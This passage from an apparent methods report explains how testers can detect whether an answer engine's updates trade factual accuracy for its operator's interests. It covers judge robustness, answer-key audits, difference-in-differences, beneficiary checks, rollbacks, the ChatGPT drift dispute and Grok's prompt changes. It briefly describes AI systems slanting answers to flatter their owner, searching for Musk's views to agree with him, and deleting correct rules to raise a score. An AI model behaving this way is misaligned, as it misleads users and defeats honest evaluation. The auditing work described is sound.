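In this example, the first condition for capture is in doubt because the own-policy score hardly changed when the same grader scored both versions. Accuracy fell by 7 points either way. If the old version had scored 79 under the new rubric, 11 of the 12 points would have come from a change in the system.

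An outside tester can make the same mistake with its own judge. If the library rents a commercial model as its judge and the company updates that model between March and June, a drop in June's scores may come from the update. The library should save every answer and regrade both versions' answers with one judge on the same day. It also needs the operator's rubrics. If the operator keeps them private, the library can write its own from the published policy, but the scores will then measure how well answers follow the stated policy, which may differ from what the operator tunes on.

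### Stress-testing the judge

Merely rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judge models records of what AI agents had done and a written safety policy, and asked them whether the behaviour was safe. They then reworded the policy in three ways that kept its meaning. One rearranged sentences, another swapped phrases of equal force, such as "must not" and "is prohibited from", and the third moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features, including the policy's scope and exceptions.

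Judge models sometimes change their verdict even when nobody changes the prompt, so the researchers measured this too and subtracted it:

extra flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a plain rerun

They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should change many verdicts from unsafe to safe.

| Judge | Flips on a plain rerun | Extra flips after same-meaning rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
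|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went in the expected direction, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy. But harmless edits also changed verdicts. Moving the exceptions produced 9.1 points of extra flips in DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper reports this as the maximum, although its results include 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash when sentences were rearranged.

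For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the harmless rewrites did, so their figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The smaller effect is still a problem for the library, which wants to detect a 3-point fall. Verdict changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, but some edits shift verdicts mostly one way. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. The library should therefore keep the judge's entire prompt fixed, including any version number or date.

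GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge, flipped its verdict no more often after harmless rewrites than on reruns, so its flips after rewrites are probably ordinary rerun noise, which a majority vote over several runs would reduce. The paper still rates it "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases after harmless rewrites.

The results also depend on the policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra flips under the first policy and the most under a second one. A good result with someone else's rubric is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will behave with the library's. The effects may be smaller when a judge checks answers against a key, which leaves less room for interpretation than ruling on safety, but the library has to measure them.

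The library could grade 200 saved answers under several equivalent wordings of its rubric and one deliberately stricter version. The equivalent wordings should change no more marks than rerunning the original rubric does, and the stricter version should lower marks. Both checks are needed because a judge that ignored its rubric would pass the first. The library can also lengthen and shorten the same answer to see whether the judge rewards padding. In the rheumatology trial, longer plans scored slightly lower, so the instruction to ignore length seems to have worked. The library should also decide beforehand how to treat verdicts that its software can't read, because counting them as flips raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

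### Losses that an average hides

Even with a good judge, an average score can hide damage. Two versions of a system might each answer 910 of 1,000 questions correctly, even though the new version misses 50 that the old one got right and makes up for them with 50 others. If the new errors are about election results and the new correct answers are about film casts, few people would call the versions equally reliable.

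Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, looked for losses of this kind in models trained to check answers. They paired questions about the same story, rewarded the models during training for getting one question in each pair right, and kept the other hidden. Some models learned from transcripts of honest debates, and others from debates in which one side had slipped in misleading arguments about the hidden question.

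For each hidden question, the researchers compared the loss with the gain on the question that training had rewarded:

Δ = (H_before − H_after) / max(κ, M_after − M_before)

H is the probability that the model answers the hidden question correctly, M is the probability that it answers the rewarded question correctly, and κ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If H falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while M rises from 0.50 to 0.90, Δ is 0.5. The researchers reworded each hidden question 100 ways and counted the question as degraded if Δ exceeded a threshold for at least one wording.

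Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the misleading debates raised its accuracy on 222 hidden questions from 63.1% to 64.0%, a higher accuracy than after training on the honest debates. But 103 of the questions had degraded, compared with 90 after the honest debates. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the model with more degraded questions.

A gap of 13 questions could be chance, although the misleading debates produced more degraded questions in all three models that Wang and colleagues tested. The count is also strict, because one bad wording in 100 is enough for a question to count as degraded. Dividing by the gain makes Δ hard to compare between models. The same 0.20 loss would give a Δ of 4 instead of 0.5 if M rose by only 0.05. Testers who want to know how much accuracy the system lost should report the numerator on its own.

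Chatbots rarely display these probabilities, but the library can ask each version the same question five times. Suppose the new version gets a question wrong all five times, after the old version got it right every time. If the chance of a correct answer were still 90%, five wrong answers in a row would happen about once in 100,000 tries, so this is almost certainly a real loss. The library should publish losses and gains separately, read the lost questions to see what they have in common, and test any pattern on new questions.

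Overall proportions can mislead in a similar way. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) had software edit a simulated hotel's prices to resemble those of a benchmark policy. They measured the mismatch by summing |p − q| over all prices, where p and q are how often the edited policy and the benchmark charge each price. A search program's edits left a mismatch of 0.214 and earned 98.9 per available room, less than the 102.8 the original prices had earned. A language model's edits left a larger mismatch of 0.266 but earned 108.5. The search program had roughly the right mix of prices but charged them in the wrong situations.

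This result came from one simulator and one main run, and hotel prices are very different from factual answers. But an AI search engine could fail in a similar way. After an update, it might still express doubt in 20% of its answers, but about settled court rulings instead of open scientific questions. A baseline that counted expressions of doubt would not show this shift.

### When to use human panels

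Human raters are slow and expensive, so the library should save them for work that records and judge models can't do well. It needs them when no record settles a question, when every sentence in an answer is true but the answer as a whole gives a false impression, and when judge models from different companies disagree. It also needs them to check the judge models' scores.

On political subjects, each answer should go to equal numbers of raters from each main camp and some who belong to none. Recruiters should ask people about their views, because guessing from age or postcode will put many in the wrong camp. Party is not always the division that matters. For questions about rent control, a panel of left-wing and right-wing homeowners would still lack tenants. None of these precautions guarantees that a panel will be right.

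Raters should not know which version produced an answer, who runs the system or how others have voted. They also need specific questions, such as "Does the record contradict any sentence here?", which people on either side of a dispute can answer by checking the record. A question like "Is this fair?" can lead raters to judge the policy instead of the answer. Raters should have the records and enough time to read them, since participants in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who worked under a time limit, accepted many wrong answers that were well argued.

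The library should report agreement within each camp as well as between camps. If raters agree with their own camp on 90% of answers and with the other camp on 60%, the dispute is probably political. If they agree with their own camp on only 60%, the questions or the instructions may be unclear.

Percentages alone can make agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

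κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two raters each accept 95% of answers at random, they will agree on 90.5% of all answers, so observed agreement of 92% gives a κ of only 0.16. In the rheumatology trial, the judge's two runs gave the same risk rating for 88% of plans, but κ was also 0.16 because 52 of the 57 plans fell into the highest category. A low κ can therefore mean that nearly all the cases were alike, so the library should publish both κ and the observed agreement.

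For grades such as high, medium and low, weighted κ penalizes a disagreement between high and low more than one between high and medium. Tempest-Walters would require a weighted κ of at least 0.61 between the judge and human experts before anyone relied on the judge.

### Auditing the answer key

Expert review does not guarantee a sound answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that uses automatic tests to decide whether a model's code is correct. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

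In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. For instance, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so it failed correct programs that used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

These percentages don't apply to the full set, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model had trouble with. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the 500.

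OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers identified 249. Some of these tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the automated process found. OpenAI sells models that are scored on these benchmarks, so an independent audit would be more credible.

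Auditing only the answers marked wrong tends to reveal where the key rejects correct answers, but not where it accepts wrong ones. It would also bias a test for capture. Suppose the new version loses 60 questions and gains 25, a net loss of 35, and the key is wrong on 20 of the lost questions and 8 of the gained ones. If the library audits only the losses and removes the 20 faulty ones, the net loss falls to 15. If it also removes the 8 faulty gains, the net loss is 23.

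The auditors should therefore get a random mix of questions that only the old version got right, only the new version got right, both got right and both got wrong, without knowing which are which. In its second audit, OpenAI had five engineers judge each flagged task before they saw the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. The library can do the same, and also hide the existing key until each auditor has worked out an answer from the records. An uncorrected key can distort the score, and in Wahi's loop it also led the software to delete correct tax rules. After the audit, the library should regrade both versions with the corrected key and publish the results under the old and corrected keys, along with every question it changed or removed.

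## Telling capture from an intended policy change

Suppose the library has audited its answer key, regraded both versions, and still finds that the operator's score rose while accuracy fell. This pattern could come from a declared trade-off, a change in the news, or an owner who wants to protect its reputation. Political scientists have a similar problem when a regulator's decisions happen to suit the industry it oversees.

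### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They compare it to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's murder, the police have a reason to look at the son, but hardly grounds to convict him. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to

1. offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that others could show to be wrong,
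2. show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards a special interest, and
3. show action and intent by that interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry gained from a policy change does not prove capture, because an industry can also gain from a mistake, a coincidence or a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that a search for winners will almost certainly find some, since every regulation moves money from someone to someone else.

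What people expected is also weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president, advising him to leave the new railroad regulator alone because it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter contains only a prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as a sign of capture.

Hardly any case meets this standard. The closest American example Carpenter and Moss offer is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry, and even there they call the proof of action and intent elusive. They accept that this standard may lead them to miss real cases.

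Each requirement has a rough counterpart in a test of an AI system.

| Carpenter's requirement | Counterpart here |
|---|---|
| A model of the public interest that others can challenge | A protected baseline, fixed in advance, with an answer key that the operator can dispute question by question |
| A shift towards a special interest | A larger fall than in a comparison system, with errors that favour a party the tester named beforehand |
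| Action and intent that plausibly caused the shift | A rollback test, which can show that the update caused the fall. Intent requires documents or testimony. |

The working definition of capture doesn't require a special interest or intent, so a tester can conclude that capture has occurred and report separately on who gained and whether they meant to.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An energy company owns an answer engine. The operator announces that, from June, any answer that mentions criticism of a company will also give the company's response, so that readers hear both sides. It warns that answers will get longer. The library turns this announcement into a change record and lists the owner, the three largest advertisers and the government as the parties that might gain from errors.

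The own-policy score is the share of answers about criticised companies that include a response. It rises from 71% to 84% when the same grader scores both versions. The protected baseline is 1,000 factual questions, and the record allows accuracy on them to fall by at most 1 percentage point. The new version incorrectly answers 80 questions that the old one got right and correctly answers 30 that the old one got wrong, so accuracy falls from 86% to 81%.

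### Comparing the fall with the change record

The operator declared that answers would get longer but did not declare the drop in accuracy. The policy's purpose could still justify the drop, but the library has to read the answers that are no longer accurate to find out.

One of the lost questions is how much a regulator fined the owner's gas supplier. The old version gave the sum, but the new version says only that the supplier worked with the regulator to resolve the matter. Presenting both sides is a good reason to add the supplier's response, but not to leave out the fine.

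Other losses might be easier to defend. If the answers have a length limit, including a company's response could leave no room for a date. Before publishing, the library should let the operator defend any of the 80 losses, and it should say which arguments it accepted.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Part of the 5-point fall may have nothing to do with the update. To estimate that part, the library puts the same questions to a comparison system, a similar one that did not undergo the change. It then subtracts the comparison system's change from the change in the system under test, a method called difference in differences:

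effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The effect is (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁), where A is the accuracy of the system under test, C is the accuracy of the comparison system, and 1 and 2 mark the dates before and after the update. Suppose the tested system's accuracy falls from 86% to 81%. Over the same period, the comparison system gets 30 questions wrong that it previously got right, and 20 right that it previously got wrong, so its accuracy falls from 84% to 83%. The effect is then (81 − 86) − (83 − 84) = −4 percentage points.

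If a system loses b questions and gains c out of n, the standard error of its change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 1.04 points for the system under test and 0.71 for the comparison system. If the two changes are independent, the standard error of the effect is √(1.04² + 0.71²), or 1.25 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to −1.5, entirely beyond the 1-point margin. If the record had allowed a fall of 3 points, the library could have shown that accuracy fell, but not that it fell by more than 3 points.

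The changes may not be independent, because both systems answer the same questions and may get the same ones wrong. If 20 of the comparison system's 30 losses were also among the 80, and the changes didn't otherwise overlap, the interval would narrow to about −6.1 to −1.9. To avoid assuming independence, the library can calculate the difference between the two systems' changes on each question and take the standard error of those 1,000 values. If many questions depend on the same facts, it should again resample whole groups.

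The method assumes that the two systems would have moved together without the update. A tester can't check this directly, but can check whether they moved together before it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) made this check for a writing tool launched in the United States, Britain and Canada. It used Australia for comparison because petitions there had followed similar trends in wording and results before the launch. After the launch, the wording changed significantly, but the petitions did no better.

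Sometimes an update reaches everyone at once, which leaves no unaffected users of the same system to compare against. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studied one such update, OpenAI's opening of ChatGPT's search feature to all users in February 2025. It compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The Gemini households were a better comparison than people who used no AI because they too had already adopted an AI assistant.

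A tester can also pretend that the update happened on an earlier date, when the estimated effect should be close to zero. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) ran this placebo test on its estimate of how Google's AI summaries affected activity on Reddit. It tried three earlier events, including Reddit's stock market launch. None had a significant effect on daily comments, but the stock market launch had a significant effect on the number of people commenting. That effect was in the opposite direction to the main result, so the researchers treated their main estimate as conservative. In the invented case, a placebo effect of −3 points in a month without an update would make the estimate of −4 much less convincing.

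A comparison system that hasn't changed can be hard to find. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms twice a day for 30 days. Three changes in the services affected four of the configurations and left little or no trace in the interface. Vasilyev identified no change in the fifth, Gemini Flash.

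The same data show that measuring on a single day can mislead. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored the actions much more neutrally than usual. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A tester who measured only on the 21st and 22nd would have seen a large change and might have attributed it to the release, even though both measurements came from Opus 5. The library should therefore test each version on several days and keep the questions in the same order. Vasilyev found that answers varied more between days, most likely because the order of the questions changed.

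Subtraction can also hide real damage. Both systems will get worse if the comparison system's operator adopts the same policy, or if the first system's errors spread across the web and into the second. The library should therefore publish the 5-point fall alongside the 4-point estimate.

### Checking which questions the system lost

If the new version had lost accuracy only on target items, where the policy was meant to change the answers, the losses would fit the announcement. All 80 losses are on protected items, but the operator may reply that the library misclassified some of them.

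To check this, two people who haven't seen the results can sort the 110 changed questions again, mixed with 110 unchanged ones. Suppose they decide that the new rule alters the required answer for 6 of the lost questions and 2 of the gained ones. Excluding these eight questions reduces the net loss from 50 to 46, so they explain very little of the fall.

The library should also check that the target items changed as intended. Barreto and colleagues showed with content moderation that a system can fail to follow a new rule in many cases even after an operator adds it to the instructions. If company responses had not become more common, the policy would hardly be in force, and its purpose could not excuse the lost accuracy.

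### Checking who gains from the errors

The beneficiary check tests whether the errors favour an identifiable party more than chance would predict. The tester has to list the parties before examining the errors, for the reason Noll gave. With enough companies, politicians and countries to choose from, a tester can always find one that benefited from 80 errors.

In the invented case, the old version got 860 questions right, and 129 of them (15%) concern the owner's interests, such as its prices, fines and accidents. If the 80 losses fell at random, about 12 would concern the owner. The library finds 36. The standard deviation for a random draw is about 3, so the excess is far too large to be luck, even after allowing for the five parties on the list.

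Questions about the same event can go wrong together, so the library should also count the events. Suppose the 36 losses concern 29 different events.

Errors about a system's owner can favour the owner or harm it. Raters who don't know who owns the system should judge whether each wrong answer makes the company look better or worse than the truth. Suppose they find that 31 answers make it look better, 2 make it look worse and 3 do neither. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that at least 31 of the 33 non-neutral answers would favour the company is about 1 in 15 million.

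Splitting the baseline into questions about the owner's interests and all other questions shows how much of the fall the first group accounts for. If 3 of the 30 gains also concern the owner, accuracy falls from 86% to 64% on questions about its interests, but only to 84% on the rest. Subtracting the comparison system's fall of about 1 point leaves a fall of about 1 point on the other questions, and chance could explain almost all of it.

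The policy might still have benefited the whole industry, since it applies to every company and could have softened the answers about all of them. *Regulatory Capture* offers a different view of capture, in which a captured regulator responds to who is speaking instead of to the merits of the argument. The library can apply this view by asking the same questions about the owner and about rival energy companies with similar records. If accuracy about the rivals also fell by 22 points, the policy probably made the answers too favorable to companies in general, but if it fell by 2 points, the owner got special treatment.

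Even special treatment doesn't prove intent. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) lists innocent reasons why a regulator's decisions might match an industry's wishes, including that public and private interests sometimes coincide. An answer engine could also favour its owner by accident. For instance, if the owner publishes more about itself than its rivals do about themselves, a rule that calls for company responses would draw on more of the owner's material. The beneficiary check shows who the errors help, but the library still has to find out how they arose.

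### Restoring the old version

In a rollback test, the operator restores the earlier rule, prompt, source list or model, and the tester checks whether results return to the baseline. In July, the library runs the restored version and the new one on the same day, and the restored version scores 85.5% while the new one scores 81%.

The restored version should also have scored about 81% if the update had nothing to do with the fall, and about 85% if the update caused all of it except the 1 point that the comparison system also lost. It scored close to 85%, and this result doesn't depend on the comparison system. If the two versions again differ on about 110 questions, the 4.5-point gap between them is more than four standard errors.

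Switching versions repeatedly is more convincing than switching once, since a coincidence would have to happen each time. Vasilyev observed something like this without arranging it. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, wrote comments that were about 16% longer, and rated the reforms as less contested. For one day in the middle of this period, it gave the January date again, and comment length and contestedness both returned to their usual levels. The next day, both shifted away again. This suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name, although a model's statements about itself don't reliably identify it.

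*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a limitation of chatbot experiments in general that also applies to rollbacks. Comparing two configurations shows what happens if one system runs instead of the other, but it combines the effects of every difference between them, including content, tone and length. A rollback can therefore show that the June release lowered accuracy, but not which part of the release did. Finding that part, and whoever is responsible for it, takes further work.

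Restoring the old settings will not recreate the old system if the answer engine learned from its users in June, or if its wrong answers are now on web pages it searches. In either case, a failed rollback is only weak evidence that the update was harmless.

The operator also controls the switch, so it could restore something other than the old version. The library can check by comparing the restored version's answers with those it saved in May. If the old version is back, the two sets should match about as often as two runs of it did at the time.

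### What would have changed the verdict

The invented case is capture under the working definition, because the own-policy score rose, accuracy fell by more than the record allowed, and neither the announcement nor its purpose covers the loss. The errors also favour the owner, which partly meets Carpenter's second requirement. Whether the case meets his third is still unclear, because nothing so far shows that the owner asked for this.

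| Step | Result | What it adds | What would have changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-policy score | 71% → 84% | The system did better by the operator's own measure. | No rise, which would suggest an ordinary defect |
| Change record | 5-point fall, 1 allowed | The operator did not declare the loss. | A specific warning that covered the lost questions |
| Comparison system | Effect of −4 points | Most of the fall is particular to this system. | A similar fall in the comparison system |
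| Sorting of questions | 74 of 80 losses still on protected items | The policy did not call for the new answers. | Losses mainly on target items |
| Beneficiary check | 36 losses where chance predicts 12 | The errors favour the owner. | About 12 losses, which would leave capture with no known beneficiary |
| Rollback | 81% → 85.5% | The update caused most of the fall. | A restored version that also scored about 81% |

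The rollback does not rule out an unrelated bug in the June release, because it would have removed the bug along with the policy. Such a bug could have caused the accuracy loss even if the policy succeeded. An unrelated bug would be unlikely to make the owner look better in 31 of 33 cases, but the library should say that it has not excluded one.

### Changes that look like capture

A system that refuses more questions can lose accuracy without stating more falsehoods. Suppose the old version had given 860 correct answers, 100 false ones and 40 refusals, and the new version gave 810, 50 and 140. Accuracy falls from 86% to 81%, as in the invented case, but the share of answered questions that are correct rises from 89.6% to 94.2%. The library should report correct, false and missing answers separately. It should also run the beneficiary check on the refusals, because a system that refuses only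 questions about its owner's accidents benefits its owner.

A rise in hedging needs to be interpreted with the same care. On its unusual days, Claude Opus 5 scored 8% or 14% of the presidential actions as zero, depending on the setting, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Its comments also used words such as "uncertain" about twice as often. Vasilyev's questions have no correct answers, so the data can't show whether Opus got better or worse, although the same shift on questions about settled facts would be a change for the worse.

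A change in the world can make either the system or the answer key out of date. If a minister resigns and the system still names her, the system is wrong, but the policy didn't cause the error. A comparison system will often make the same mistake, and restoring the old version will not fix it. If the system names her successor and the answer key doesn't, the key is wrong. A comparison system can then mislead the tester, because if only the system under test searches current news, only that system will lose marks, even though its answer is correct. A blind audit of the key can catch this.

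A new answer format can also lower the score if the scoring program can't read it. If the program checks whether the first word is "yes" or "no", and an update makes the system begin with a sentence of context, the program may mark every answer wrong. Evaluators should read a sample of the answers newly marked wrong before calculating an effect.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Several of these problems came up together in an early dispute about whether ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the paper's first version, released in July, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy had "plummeted",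 and wrongly said that the test repeated the same number, when it used 500 different ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime. A system that calls every number prime scores 100% on such a test without doing any arithmetic. A system that calls a share q of all numbers prime, regardless of what they are, scores q on primes and 1 − q on composite (non-prime) numbers. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 50% whatever q is.

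Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 shifted the other way. They concluded that the models' behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence GPT-4 had lost an ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, a much smaller drop but still a large one. The two results differ partly because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a prime factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 19 in 20 of which have a prime factor below 30. The March version could identify many of these easier composites,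 while the June version called nearly every number composite.

The revised paper also gives a likely reason, which is that the June version did not follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step. That instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's accuracy was about 51% with or without it. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

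Two other findings involved changes that a tester could mistake for lost ability. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March, which is a change in willingness. It also seemed to get worse at writing code, but the test checked only whether the output ran exactly as written. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the June version had started adding text around the code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

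Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first version of the test could not show a lost ability. But their distinction between ability and behaviour is a weaker defence for an answer engine, because a programmer might recover the old performance with a new prompt, while someone who asks about a fine will read whatever the system writes. A test for capture should therefore measure behaviour under ordinary use and distinguish a change in accuracy from a shift in which answer the system tends to guess. For yes-or-no questions, the test should include as many questions whose correct answer is yes as questions whose correct answer is no, and report a separate error rate for each group.

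None of this was evidence of capture. Nobody had measured an own-policy score, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not alleging deliberate degradation. Outsiders could check the claim quickly because OpenAI had kept both versions available and the researchers had made their work easy to reproduce.

### Whether a declared policy can be capture

The working definition excludes harm that the operator declared in advance. Many scholars of regulation would not accept this. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers regulation "in law or application", so a law can be captured even if a legislature passed it in public. They cite George Stigler's classic examples, truck weight limits and occupational licences, which came mostly from legislatures. By the same reasoning, if the energy company announced that its answer engine would no longer mention the owner's fines, the policy would still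 be captured.

The opposing view is that an open decision by people entitled to make it is politics rather than capture, however bad the result. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the same book, highlights two chapters that support this view. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argue that weak enforcement of mine safety can reflect "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". Christopher Carrigan examines the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials had taken bribes, but when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development, it was following its mandate, with broad public support. Wallach objects that a charge of capture lets the accuser avoid showing why a policy is bad.

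In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of statutes as a benchmark for the public interest, so that capture means policy that serves industry at the expense of that intent. This makes capture easier to measure, but it offers no way to recognise a statute that the industry wrote for itself. Using an operator's stated policy as the benchmark has the same weakness.

The argument from elections is weaker for a private company, because nobody voted for the operator of an answer engine. Users who dislike a declared policy can leave, but only if they know about it and have an alternative. Announcing the policy on a page that few people read discloses it, but hardly shows that users consented.

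It still seems better not to count declared harm as capture. The test can establish that accuracy fell and that the operator didn't say so, but it can't settle the political question of whether a declared policy is legitimate. The tester should publish the loss of accuracy whether or not the operator declared the policy. If documents show that the owner dictated the policy, people can reasonably call it captured in Carpenter's sense.

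To count as declared, the loss must appear in an announcement that came before the update, reached users, and was as specific as an entry in a change record.

### Five possible verdicts

An ordinary defect can resemble capture if it ships in the same release as a successful policy. In capture, the same change raises the own-policy score and lowers accuracy, as deleting the tax rules did in Wahi's loop. By contrast, the loss in the agents that Galozy trained is best classed as a defect, because their score in the common case did not rise and nobody stood to gain.

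| Verdict | What the tester finds | How the invented case could have looked | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | The losses match a cost declared in advance, or lie on target items. | The lost questions concern fines under appeal, which the operator had said it would stop reporting. | The tester publishes the size of the cost, and the operator keeps to the declared limit. |
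| Undeclared trade-off | The operator did not announce the loss, but it follows from the policy's stated purpose. | Company responses crowd out dates in answers about every company. | The operator declares the cost and decides again whether the policy is worth it. |
| Ordinary defect | The own-policy score did not rise, or the fall has a separate cause. | The release also contained a bug that garbled sums of money. | The operator fixes the fault, and the tester repeats the test. |
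| Capture | The own-policy score rose, the same change lowered a protected baseline beyond the margin, and neither a declaration nor the stated purpose covers the loss. | The case as described, unless a separate bug turns up. | The operator restores the baseline and opens its records. The tester reports the evidence on beneficiaries and intent separately. |
| Undecided | No record from before the change, no usable comparison or rollback, or too few questions. | With 250 questions and the same percentages, the effect would lie between −8.9 and +0.9 points. | The tester publishes the figures without a verdict, and says what evidence would settle the case. |

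## Tracing what moved the system

The rollback in the invented case tied the loss of accuracy to the energy company's June release, but not to any one part of it. The remedy depends on which part caused the loss, so the tester has to restore one part at a time.

Suppose that in the June release the operator introduced the rule about company responses and added companies' own press pages to the list of permitted sources. The library tests all four combinations of these two changes on the same day.

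| | Old sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Old instruction | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| New instruction | 84.5% | 81.0% |

The new instruction alone lowers the score by 1 point and the new sources alone lower it by half a point, which with 1,000 questions could both be noise. Together they lower it by 4.5 points, probably because the system now has to find a company's response and finds one on the press pages. Restoring only the old instruction would recover 4 points, and restoring only the old sources would recover 3.5, so a tester who tried just one of these would blame that change and miss the other half of the cause.

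Testing every combination of k changes takes 2ᵏ runs, so a release with five changes needs 32. Usually only the operator can run them. Outsiders need other methods, which depend on the suspected cause.

### Operator instructions

Many companies sell access to their models through a programming interface (API) that lets customers write the system prompt. An outsider with copies of an operator's system prompts can ask the model the same questions with no system prompt, with the current one, and with earlier ones. If the model stays the same, any difference in the answers that is larger than the variation between reruns comes from the system prompt.

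Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much a prompt can affect a chatbot's output and how hard it is to learn who wanted that prompt. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, published in February 2025, that Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

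In July xAI changed the instructions again, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users soon complained that Grok had tilted to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Later that month, users found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contentious questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model, when asked "What do you think?", inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched the social network X for his position. xAI then changed the system prompt. If this account is right, nobody had written an instruction to agree with Musk, so a tester who only read the prompt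 would have missed the behavior that the searches revealed.

The New York Times tested Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at various times. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok back closer to neutral.

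If the reporters used the same model throughout, this design rules out a change in the model's training as the cause of the shifts. The comparison with the bare model is consistent with this. The Decoder also reports that a business version called "Unprompted Grok" gave more neutral answers.

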